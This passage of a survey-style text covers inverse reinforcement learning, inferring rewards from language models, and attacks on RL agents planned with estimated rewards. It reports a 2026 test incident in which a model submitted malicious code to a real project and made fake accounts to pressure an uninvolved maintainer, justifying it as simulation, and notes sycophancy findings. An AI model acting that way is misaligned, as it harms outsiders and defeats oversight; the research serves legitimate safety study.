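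$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\text{soft}}(s') - V_{\text{soft}}(s)$$

The right side is the true reward plus potential shaping, so using $\log \pi$ as the reward lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, $V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)$. For any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$V^{\pi_1}_{\log \pi}(s_0) - V^{\pi_2}_{\log \pi}(s_0) = V^{\pi_1}_R(s_0) - V^{\pi_2}_R(s_0)$$

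Suppose an agent in the five cells pursues P according to this model. The observer sees only how often it takes each action:

| Action | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Step right from cell 2 | 0.539 | −0.617 |
| Step right from cell 3 | 0.580 | −0.544 |
| Stay in cell 3 | 0.272 | −1.301 |
| Stay in cell 4 | 0.681 | −0.385 |

With these logarithms as rewards, walking to cell 4 and staying there is worth $-0.617 - 0.9 \times 0.544 - 8.1 \times 0.385$, or about −4.2. Stopping in cell 3 is worth $-0.617 - 9 \times 1.301$, or about −12.3. The difference is 8.1, exactly as under P. An agent pursuing Q would stay in cell 3 more often, with a probability of about 0.39, and the same calculation would give 2.025, the correct difference under Q.

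In the other softmax model, the agent values each action as if it will act optimally afterwards. Here the observer can subtract the log probability of the most likely action in each state from the log probability of every action in that state. This gives $\beta$ times the true reward plus potential shaping, so value differences are again correct up to scale.

### What the comparison requires

The result needs less than full knowledge of the reward, but it still depends on four conditions:

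- **A known discount factor.** The observer must use the demonstrator's discount factor to compare the policies. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recalls earlier proofs that choices alone cannot separate this factor from the rewards. Rust's two equally good fits with 90 separate costs are an example.
- **The same dynamics.** The new policy must operate in the environment where the observer watched the demonstrator.
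- **Every action sometimes taken.** The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the observer cannot judge a policy that uses an action the demonstrator never takes.
- **The right behavioural model.** If the demonstrator has a habit of making one particular mistake, the logarithm will treat that mistake as valuable.

Rare actions can cause large errors even when their probability isn't zero. If clinicians use a drug in one case in a thousand, a record of a thousand cases could easily contain two uses. The observer would overestimate the log-probability by $\log 2 = 0.69$. For a policy that gives the drug at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the total error would be 6.9. Van der Laan and colleagues derive a correction for the bias that flexible machine-learning estimates of the policy and dynamics can introduce, and use it to construct confidence intervals. These intervals account for limited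 data but not for a wrong behavioural model.

An observer doing IRL from fixed records also has to estimate the dynamics. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that explaining an expert's choices requires accurate dynamics only for the states and actions the expert visits, which saves a lot of data. But a new policy may visit others, and the observer then needs accurate dynamics for those too.

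A more basic problem is deciding why the demonstrator's choices vary. In the two-treatment example, with blood pressure missing, the logarithms are −0.29 for B and −1.39 for A. Always giving B therefore scores −0.29, while the doctors' practice scores −0.56 on average. If the doctors choose A by mistake, always giving B is an improvement. If they choose A because of something they know, the comparison leaves out the benefit of that knowledge.

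Rawat and Rust explain that, in the economists' version of the model, the entropy term equals the expected payoff from things the agent sees and the observer doesn't. Adding the entropy of the doctors' choices, 0.56, raises their score to 0. Always giving B has no entropy, so its score stays at −0.29, below the doctors'. Van der Laan and colleagues leave the entropy term out when they define a policy's value. Whether it belongs there depends on whether the variation in choices comes from error or private information.

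### New dynamics and absolute values

Like the table version of reward F, $\log \pi$ contains shaping calculated under the old dynamics, so the observer needs the reward itself if the dynamics change.

$\log \pi$ also can't give the absolute value of a policy. Stopping in cell 3 has a true value of 0, so its score of −12.3 doesn't mean that the agent suffers there. Absolute values matter when the alternative is outside the model, as when someone offers to pay the agent to leave the row.

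Economists deal with both problems by adding a normalisation, an assumption that fixes part of the reward in advance. Van der Laan and colleagues allow any normalisation of the form

$$\sum_a \nu(a \mid s)\, R(s,a) = g(s)$$

where $\nu$ is a reference policy and $g$ is known for every state. In the simplest case, $\nu$ always takes one action whose reward the observer knows. Averaging the earlier equation for $\log \pi$ over the actions of $\nu$ gives

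$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = g(s) - \sum_a \nu(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{a,s'} \nu(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\text{soft}}(s')$$

This is an ordinary equation for the value of a fixed policy, so it has exactly one solution. Once the observer has $V_{\text{soft}}$, the equation for $\log \pi$ gives the reward of every action.

If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too. Suppose the true reward is P, but the observer assumes that staying put always gives a reward of 0, which is false in cell 4. The only reward that fits both the agent's behaviour and the assumption is 9 for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4, $-9$ for stepping back, and 0 for everything else. In the original row, comparisons based on this reward are still correct. From cell 2, the walk to cell 4 is still worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ and stopping in cell 3 is still worth 0.

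Suppose someone blocks the way into cell 4, so that an attempt to step right leaves the agent in cell 3. The inferred reward still gives 9 for each attempt, so pushing against the barrier forever appears to be worth 90, although the agent would gain nothing. The absolute values are wrong even without the barrier. For an agent already in cell 4, staying there is worth 10, but under the inferred reward it is worth 0, so an observer who relied on the inferred reward would advise the agent to accept a reward of 5 for leaving.

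### Which predictions about people need a normalisation

Economists often want to predict behaviour under an untried policy, which they call a counterfactual. This does not always require the true reward. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) calls a counterfactual identified if every reward that fits the observed choices leads to the same prediction.

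They choose one action $J$ as a reference. Let $R_a$ be the list of rewards for action $a$ in each state, and $T_a$ the matrix of transition probabilities under that action. All rewards that fit the data then satisfy

$$R_a = A_a R_J + b_a, \qquad A_a = (I - \gamma T_a)(I - \gamma T_J)^{-1}$$

The observer can compute $A_a$ and $b_a$ from the data, so only $R_J$ is unknown. A counterfactual is identified if $R_J$ has no effect on the predicted choices. Suppose the new rewards are $H_a R_a + g_a$, where $H_a$ and $g_a$ are known, and the new dynamics turn $A_a$ into $\tilde A_a$. The condition is then

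$$H_a A_a = \tilde A_a H_J \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Adding a fixed amount to a reward leaves each $H_a$ as the identity matrix, so the condition holds. Changing the dynamics usually changes $A_a$, and the condition then fails.

| Change | Is the new behaviour identified? |
|---|---|
| Add amounts chosen in advance to the rewards | Yes |
| Multiply every reward by the same number | Yes |
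| Remove an option, with the remaining dynamics unchanged | Yes |
| Add an option | Only if its reward and dynamics are suitable combinations of existing ones |
| Change some rewards by a percentage | Generally not |
| Change the dynamics | Generally not |

A government may want to predict how much better or worse off a policy will make people, as well as how they will behave. Predicting the change in welfare requires a further condition, which holds if the policy adds amounts chosen in advance to the rewards, but not if it multiplies every reward by the same number, because the effect on welfare then depends on how large the rewards were to begin with.

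The data alone don't determine Rust's forecast of the demand for engines. If the cost of replacement rises by 10 per cent, the increase in dollars depends on the original cost, including any part of it that varies with the old engine's mileage. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that different rewards fit Zurcher's choices equally well but imply different responses to such a rise. Rust got a single forecast by assuming that the cost of replacement is the same at every mileage and that an engine with no miles on it costs nothing to run.

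In a simulation of a firm that enters and leaves a market, such assumptions can lead to wrong predictions about the effect of a subsidy. A researcher who wrongly sets the firm's fixed costs to zero will overestimate its profits, and must then overestimate the cost of entry to explain why it doesn't enter more often. The fitted model still reproduces the firm's behaviour perfectly. But if a subsidy covers a percentage of the entry cost, the model overestimates the size of the subsidy and exaggerates how often the firm will enter and leave. If the researcher instead sets the value of closing down to zero, the model may even predict an effect in the wrong direction.

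Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in data on American farmland. Using land resale prices as extra evidence about the value of each field, they rejected an earlier model's assumption that some costs of switching between crops and other uses were zero. The long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns is an identified counterfactual, and the old and new models still gave the same prediction for it. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to an increase in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause.

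This is encouraging for some uses of inferred rewards, because a researcher can check the condition before making the forecast. Assuming a particular structure for the reward can also help the researcher. They can then often predict the response to more volatile prices or demand, even though the volatility changes the dynamics. But the assumed structure has to be right. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that the assumed distribution of private shocks matters both when the researcher estimates the rewards and when they calculate the new behaviour.

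Even a fixed subsidy becomes hard to analyse when several agents respond to one another. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that a firm's rivals affect its choices in much the same way as the dynamics do. If a subsidy changes the rivals' behaviour, the firm in effect faces new dynamics, and its response is no longer identified. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) looks for the missing information in data from several sets of dynamics, much as Rolland and colleagues do for a single agent.

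### Whose aims the reward measures

Even if all these conditions hold and the observer ranks two policies correctly, the ranking is by the demonstrator's aims. A reward inferred from clinicians may include the effort of monitoring a drug or the wish to avoid blame, whereas a patient may care mostly about survival and side effects. A hospital that correctly infers what the clinicians want still has to decide how much weight to give those aims.

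The softmax model also makes shared mistakes hard to discover. If every clinician gives too much fluid because of the same false belief, that choice is frequent, so the logarithm of its frequency is high and a policy that gives less fluid scores badly. Discovering the mistake would take data beyond the clinicians' choices, such as how patients fared.

In a Danish study of car taxes that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues found that lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol could leave most citizens better off by their own inferred preferences. They sensibly calculated the effects on tax revenue and carbon dioxide emissions separately, since a driver's choice of car does not show how much either should count.

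## Inferring the rewards behind language models' behaviour

With language models, unlike with people, researchers can compare an inferred reward with a known one, because developers train these models on explicit rewards.

A language model is a policy that chooses each token given the text so far. When the task is a single reply to a prompt, it is simpler to treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole reply $y$ as one action. The episode ends with the reply, so there are no later states that the observer could model incorrectly.

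### The trace of a reward in a model's probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of replies and then train the language model to score highly on it. They also penalise the language model for drifting from the base model it started as, because the reward model is accurate only for text like the text people compared. If $\pi_0$ is the base model, training maximises the following quantity for each prompt:

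$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[R(x,y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\alpha)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\alpha)$$

To check this, use the second formula to replace $R$ in the first. The objective becomes $\alpha \log Z(x)$ minus $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, and that divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same. Taking logarithms then gives the reward in terms of the two models:

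$$R(x,y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this relation to train a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. An observer can also use it to infer a reward from a trained model. Suppose the base model answers a prompt courteously with probability 0.6 and rudely with 0.4, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.41 and −1.39, so the courteous reply has a reward higher by $1.79\alpha$.

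The observer can manage without the probabilities too. Take two replies to the same prompt, one from each model, in random order. The odds that $y_1$ is the one from the trained model are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \exp\left(\frac{R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)}{\alpha}\right)$$

In the example, the odds for the courteous reply are $(0.9 \times 0.4)/(0.6 \times 0.1) = 6$, and the logarithm of 6 is again 1.79. The observer can therefore learn the reward by training a network to guess which model produced each reply.

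### What the trace leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because each reply's weight and $Z(x)$ grow or shrink by the same factor. So the observer can compare the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, but not of replies to different prompts. This is harmless for a chatbot that has no influence over its prompts, but it matters for an agent that can steer a conversation or pick its next task.

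Dividing a reply's reward among its tokens adds more ambiguity. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that ordinary fine-tuning on example replies is a form of token-level IRL, and recovers a reward for each token from the tuned model. But these rewards depend on the choice of baseline, and potential shaping allows many different baselines.

The formula also assumes that training reached its optimum. If training had stopped when the rude reply's probability was 0.39 instead of 0.1, the same calculation would give a reward difference about forty times smaller, even though the reward model was the same. If the base model never produces some reply, the trained model won't either, however highly that reply is rewarded. Any tendency to be polite that the base model already had cancels out of the ratio, so the observer sees only what training added.

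In the experiments below, researchers take the "true reward" to be the classifier or reward model used in training, and compare the inferred reward with it. But a badly trained model may have learned to optimise something else, and a reward that accurately explained its behaviour would then differ from the one used in training.

### A toxicity reward in two small models

Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, ran one of these tests on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used RLHF to make the models less toxic, with a RoBERTa toxicity classifier as the reward. They then generated replies from the models before and after training and fitted a reward that scored the later replies above the earlier ones, giving twice the weight to pairs it ranked in the wrong order. The models always picked their most likely token, which made the replies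 repeatable but discarded the reply frequencies that the formula uses to infer the reward.

The best recovered reward classified text as toxic or harmless with 80.4 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 78.2 per cent for the larger. For the smaller model, the correlation between recovered and true rewards stayed low and unstable over 30 rounds of training, even as accuracy rose. The recovered reward could therefore separate toxic from harmless text without getting the scores within each group right.

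A revised version from 2025 reports the errors on harmless and toxic text separately. The reward inferred from the smaller model correctly classified 99.2 per cent of harmless text but only half of the toxic text. The reward inferred from the larger model correctly classified 95.2 per cent of toxic text but misclassified about a quarter of the harmless text. Both models had learned from the same kind of classifier, but an auditor would have described the smaller one as lenient and the larger one as strict.

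The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the true reward model on only 72.0 per cent of test cases. In another 14.6 per cent, the recovered reward was right about the toxicity and the true reward model was wrong. Joselowitz and colleagues take this as a sign of better detection, which is fair if the aim is to detect toxic text, but these cases also count as errors if the aim is to find out which reward the model was trained on.

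Small edits to the text also show mismatches between the recovered rewards and the true one. Deleting the insult from the end of a complaint about a Wikipedia page raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13, but raised the smaller model's recovered reward only from 1.37 to 1.39. Paraphrasing a polite notice about deleting an article barely changed its true reward, but cut both recovered rewards by more than half.

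Repeated runs with identical settings gave accuracies from below 30 per cent to above 80 per cent for the smaller model, and from about 30 to 70 per cent for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues attribute this spread to non-identifiability. Some of it may come from unstable training, since two rewards illustrate non-identifiability only if they explain the replies equally well. Either way, an auditor without the toxicity labels would not have known which reward to pick, because Joselowitz and colleagues found their best rewards after many attempts and saw no consistent pattern in which ones turned out best.

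They also retrained the original models on the recovered rewards and measured how often the results produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts:

| Model | Before RLHF | After RLHF on the true reward | After RLHF on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 23.5% | 24.7% |

The recovered reward worked well for the smaller model. The result for the larger one is hard to interpret, because the true reward had hardly reduced toxicity on these prompts either.

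The researchers also tried to recover rewards from models whose RLHF had done little to reduce toxicity, so their behaviour contained almost no evidence of the reward used in training. The reward inferred from the smaller model gave nearly every text a score of about 425 and classified all the toxic test examples as harmless.

### Narrowing a distribution over rewards

An auditor who infers a single reward from each run cannot tell that another run would give a different one. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore infer a distribution over rewards, as Bayesian IRL does. They used models of up to 8 billion parameters, again made less toxic by RLHF with a known classifier. For each prompt, they took one continuation of about 20 tokens from the base model and one from the trained model.

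Bou and colleagues model the reward as a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal representation of the text, $R_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y)$. The prior over the weights is bell-shaped and centred on zero. They split the evidence into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior narrows.

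For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they compared one round of inference with five:

| | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Chance that a random harmless text outscores a random toxic one | 79.5% | 83.2% |
| Uncertainty about single texts that comes from the reward itself | 0.127 | 0.068 |

The drop of 701 in the log-determinant is a sum over all the weights, so it can be large even if the uncertainty about each weight shrinks only a little. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's representation, the typical standard deviation shrank by only about 16 per cent. The narrower posterior also ranked pairs no better. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives in one batch or five, so dividing the evidence into rounds can't by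 itself resolve an ambiguity. The narrowing must come from extra evidence or from the approximation that Bou and colleagues use.

An accuracy of 75 per cent may be better than it sounds. In the earlier example, both models reply courteously to the same prompt more than half the time, and the true reward then scores the two replies equally. With ties broken at random, even the true reward would identify the trained model's reply only 65 per cent of the time. It is therefore more useful to compare an inferred reward's accuracy with the true reward's accuracy on the same pairs.

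With Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy on pairs rose slightly to 77.3 per cent, and the chance of ranking a harmless text above a toxic one rose to 91.6 per cent. Bou and colleagues also tried a reward for helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity. For helpfulness, the larger model barely improved the accuracy on pairs, from 72.5 to 72.9 per cent.

### Warnings about unfamiliar prompts

A distribution over rewards can also show where the audit is unreliable. If the plausible rewards disagree about a text, the auditor shouldn't trust their average. Bou and colleagues found that this disagreement had a correlation of 0.989 with the text's distance from the training data. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because their model makes it nearly inevitable. With independent uncertainties $\sigma_i$ about the weights, the variance of the reward is

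$$\text{Var}[R(y)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\phi_i(y)^2$$

They had shifted and rescaled the features to average zero over the training data, so this sum is a kind of squared distance from the typical training text.

In a more informative test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked which signals could tell the resulting replies from ordinary ones. A random altered case had a higher variance than a random ordinary one 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Using the toxicity classifier's score instead gave only 55 to 58 per cent, barely better than guessing. The variance is therefore good at detecting unusual text, which is useful for judging a new policy that writes differently from the old one. It doesn't show whether the inferred reward is wrong on such text, and a wrong reward can pass unnoticed on familiar text.

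### Training a new model on the inferred reward

In the last stage of the audit, Bou and colleagues trained the base model on the average inferred reward. Before training, their base models produced toxic text for about 12 to 26 per cent of a set of high-risk prompts. Training on the classifier that supplied the true reward lowered that rate to 2 per cent or less for most models. Over five runs with Llama-3.2-1B, training on the inferred rewards from the second round onward reduced toxicity about as well as training on the true reward.

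The first-round reward failed because the model trained on it avoided toxic words by writing fragments, such as the reply "Edit. And". Accuracy on pairs would probably not have exposed this fault, since the one-round reward in the table ranked pairs as well as the five-round one. McKinney and colleagues found the same problem when they retrained policies from scratch. The low toxicity of the retrained 70-million-parameter model is weak evidence on its own, because a model that writes nonsense can score well on toxicity.

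Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, repeated this kind of test with the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B and five different reward models. For each prompt, the inference method had to pick out the trained model's reply from several base-model replies. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. It was lowest for a reward model that combines several objectives, which suggests that richer rewards are harder to recover, though this is only one example. In one set of tests, increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89.

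They then trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's replies to those of the original trained model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no overall preference. On the true reward, the base model scored 2.15, the model trained on the inferred reward 4.41 and the original trained model 4.55. But a model trained directly on the pairs with Rafailov and colleagues' method, which uses no separate reward network, scored 4.52. A good score in this test therefore shows that the pairs contain enough information to copy the trained model. It is much weaker evidence that the inferred reward would be right on other prompts or with a different starting model.

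### How much the observers already knew

The reward was easier to infer in all three studies because the observers had the model from just before the training and could give it and the trained model the same prompts, and because a single reward accounted for the difference between the two. A company auditing its own model may have all these advantages, but an outsider who can only use the finished product usually doesn't have the earlier model.

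Most commercial models also go through several stages of training. If each stage reaches its optimum and penalises drift from the stage before, the log-ratios add up:

$$\log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{R_1(x,y)}{\alpha_1} + \frac{R_2(x,y)}{\alpha_2} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

An observer who compares the final model with the first one can recover this sum but can't separate its two parts. If one stage rewarded honesty and another rewarded pleasing the user, the two rewards could partly cancel.

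The researchers also knew they were looking for toxicity, so they chose prompts likely to provoke toxic replies and scored the results for it. If a developer had also rewarded a model for recommending a particular airline whenever someone asked about holidays, an auditor who used only the toxicity prompts would miss that reward, however narrow the posterior became.

Beigi and colleagues take a step towards finding unwanted goals by splitting the inferred reward into features and looking for those that are unusually strong in replies that exploit flaws in the reward model. In one test, penalising these features and retraining the language model cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent and slightly increased its refusals of harmful ones. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so somebody must already have noticed it.

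The experiments show that, when the true reward is narrow, a reward inferred from a small model's replies can rank other replies to similar prompts fairly well, and can sometimes be used to train a similar model. Joselowitz and colleagues warn that attackers could also exploit inferred rewards.

### Value trade-offs in models with no known reward

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave up comparing the inferred reward with a known one, which let them study closed commercial models. They used a behavioural model from research on human politeness. In a typical scenario, somebody has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates at one to five stars. The language model chooses what the speaker will say from four descriptions and their negations.

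The behavioural model is softmax choice over a weighted sum of three aims:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

The three goals are to tell the listener the truth, to make the listener feel good, and to appear to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness. Another number, $\phi$, describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The observer infers all these numbers from how often the model chooses each phrase for each rating.

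The study covered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. Without special instructions, those that reasoned briefly before answering projected more honesty than those that didn't, with $\phi$ higher by about 0.23. More reasoning made no significant further difference. The inferred numbers predicted held-out choices with a mean squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for numbers drawn at random, though almost any sensible fit should beat random numbers.

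Murthy and colleagues had a better check, because they could tell the models which aim to pursue. Models told to be informative got a higher inferred weight on telling the truth, as expected. Models told to make the listener feel good got a lower weight on truth, but the main increase was in the weight on appearances rather than on the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of sycophancy. It could also be a fault in the behavioural model. Someone who wants to seem kind and someone who wants to be kind would choose many of the same phrases from a list of eight, so the division between these two weights may depend heavily on the formula. Murthy and colleagues caution that these aims might not be the ones that best describe language models.

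They also followed two open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters through training, with eight combinations of base model, feedback data and training method. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or the method did. The log-ratio methods would miss the base model's contribution, because it cancels out of the ratio. Fitting the trained model's choices directly includes that contribution, which helps predict what the model will say but makes it harder to find out what the training rewarded.

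### When a model's conduct and its stated judgement differ

A reward inferred from a model's answers, such as its choice of a phrase about a cake, may fail to predict what the model does as an agent carrying out a task over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a serious case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The attack caused no real-world harm.

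The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation and also asked the model about it directly. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. During the task, the model often reasoned that the people were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. Other companies' models gave similar results.

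An observer who inferred a reward from the model's answers would conclude that it assigns a large negative reward to harming people. An observer who used its actions would face the old problem of separating rewards from beliefs. Suppose the model assigns a reward of 1 to a successful attack and −10 to harming a real person, and believes there is a 5 per cent chance that the target is real. The expected reward of attacking is then $1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, so the model attacks. A model that is certain the target is real but assigns only −0.5 to harming a person has the same expected reward and also attacks.

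Under the first explanation, a model that is told the target is real should stop attacking if it believes the statement, whereas under the second it should continue. The unchanged attack rate is therefore evidence against the first explanation, but not decisive evidence, because a model that keeps finding reasons to think it is in a simulation may not have believed what it was told.

Under either explanation, the model's answers would have misled anyone trying to predict its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An auditor inferring a reward should likewise include records of long tasks, since a model has no opportunity to pressure a software maintainer in a 20-token reply to a prompt about toxicity.

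## Experiments on attacks planned with an inferred reward

Joselowitz and colleagues warned that attackers could exploit rewards inferred from language models, and a study from October 2026 examines the theft of such rewards. An attack is easier to measure on simpler victims, such as simulated robots and game-playing agents, because researchers know exactly how much reward the victim has lost.

### The attacker's problem

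McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attacker that interferes with a victim following a fixed policy $\pi$. The attacker may, for example, change what the victim sees, which action takes effect or what state the environment is in. It has to choose from a limited set $N$ of ways to interfere, because some are physically impossible and others would attract attention. Its usual aim is to minimise the victim's value:

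$$\min_{\nu \in N} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\nu$ is the attacker's policy and $R$ is the victim's true reward. Because $\pi$ stays fixed, the victim's reactions are part of the attacker's environment. McMahan and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is therefore another Markov decision process, which ordinary planning or reinforcement learning can solve.

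Knowing the victim's reward can help an attacker predict how the victim will react and measure how bad each outcome is for the victim. An attacker that can experiment on the victim sees its reactions directly and needs the reward only to measure harm, but an attacker that has only recordings may need it for both.

McMahan and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the victim's reward at every step, and much of the research on attacks makes a similar assumption. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is unrealistic. Developers use the reward during training, but the finished agent runs without it. A robot's training reward may also include penalties for effort or force that an outsider cannot know. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party*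 (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also describes victims' rewards as "often private". An attacker without the reward needs a substitute, such as an inferred reward.

### Signals of success and failure

Zheng and colleagues replace the victim's reward with a signal that is 1 if the victim completes its task and 0 otherwise. They trained attackers on this signal to tamper slightly with what simulated walking and running robots sensed. They then measured how much of its real reward each robot still collected. These are the averages for robots with no special defences:

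| Robot | No attack | Random tampering | Earlier attack method | Best of four new methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 80 | 80 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,253 | 895 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 351 | 188 |

An attacker that knows only whether the victim succeeds can thus reduce the victim's reward by 80 per cent or more without ever seeing that reward. This makes sense because these robots earn most of their reward by running fast and staying upright, so failing the task is nearly the same as losing reward. Robots trained to resist tampering kept more of their reward, but the best attacks still reduced it by between a third and just over half for one such type.

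The table can't show what the attacker loses by not having the true reward, because Zheng and colleagues gave the earlier method the same success signal. Their results in two-player games have the same limitation. In one game, where a runner has to get past a blocker, the new method raised the attacker's success rate from 59.64 to 83.91 per cent through better exploration, not better information about the runner's reward.

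Peng and colleagues use more detailed signs of failure. Their attackers are bystanders with no part in the victims' task, such as neutral soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II or extra cars in a driving simulator. The rules for failure are based on damage to the victims and delays to their task. The bystanders can't see everything, so a neural network estimates a score for each step from what they see. In a battle with eight soldiers on each side, the attack cut the victims' win rate from 95 to 8 per cent. In the driving simulator, their success rate fell from 100 to 12 per cent on a motorway and from 72 to 28 per cent at a junction.

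The experiments also compared this estimate with a traditional attacker's reward, which is the victim's reward with its sign reversed. In the eight-soldier battle, attacks planned with the estimate lowered the victim's win rate by 80 percentage points, compared with 20 for the traditional reward. On the motorway, the reductions were 90 and 25 points. In the hardest battle, both attacks lowered the win rate by 90 points.

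Peng and colleagues suggest that the attacker does better with the estimated reward than with the true one because reversing the victim's true reward gives almost nothing but negative feedback early in training, which makes it hard to learn from. The comparison therefore mostly shows which signal is easier to learn from. It also measures wins, not the victims' reward. If harm means lost reward, an attacker that could optimise perfectly would do at least as well with the true reward as with an estimate.

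### A copy of the victim

An attacker can also learn to predict the victim's actions without inferring its reward. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) train an imitator to copy the victim's policy while the attacker learns to play against the victim. At each step, the attacker receives the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action. They tested this in four games between simulated bodies and ran 1,000 rounds for each result.

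| Game | Attacker's win rate, earlier method | Attacker's win rate, with an imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty kicks | 80% | 89% |
| Getting past a blocker | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo between humanoids | 36% | 72% |
| Sumo between four-legged robots | 2% | 3% |

In the last game a victim can easily force a draw, and both methods won or drew about 80 per cent of the time. Bui and colleagues then hid the victim from the attackers. In humanoid sumo, the attacker with an imitator still won 66 per cent of its matches, while the earlier method's win rate fell to 1 per cent, so the imitator's predictions carried useful information.

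The imitator replaces the reward only for predicting the victim's behaviour. The attacker still measures harm with the victim's reward, which Bui and colleagues treat as obvious in these games. This assumption is reasonable for sumo, but it wouldn't be for a hospital or a bus company.

A copied policy can also become useless if the victim changes its behaviour. In Bui and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example, an attacker trained against a victim who always plays rock learns to play paper, then loses every round if the victim switches to scissors. An inferred reward might still apply after such a switch, because winning would still be the victim's goal. This applies Russell's 1998 argument for transfer to an opponent. Most of these experiments can't test the argument, because they keep the victim's policy fixed.

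### Values inferred from recordings

*Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, 2021), an undergraduate thesis, comes closer to IRL. It considers attackers that have recordings of the victim's ordinary behaviour but little or no chance to experiment on it. The attacker and victim each control a team of eleven in a simulated football match. From the recordings, the method infers what the victim will do and how much it values its situation and its options. One team's gain is roughly the other's loss, so the negative of the victim's value is a rough estimate of the attacker's own. The attacker should therefore learn faster if it is given this estimate.

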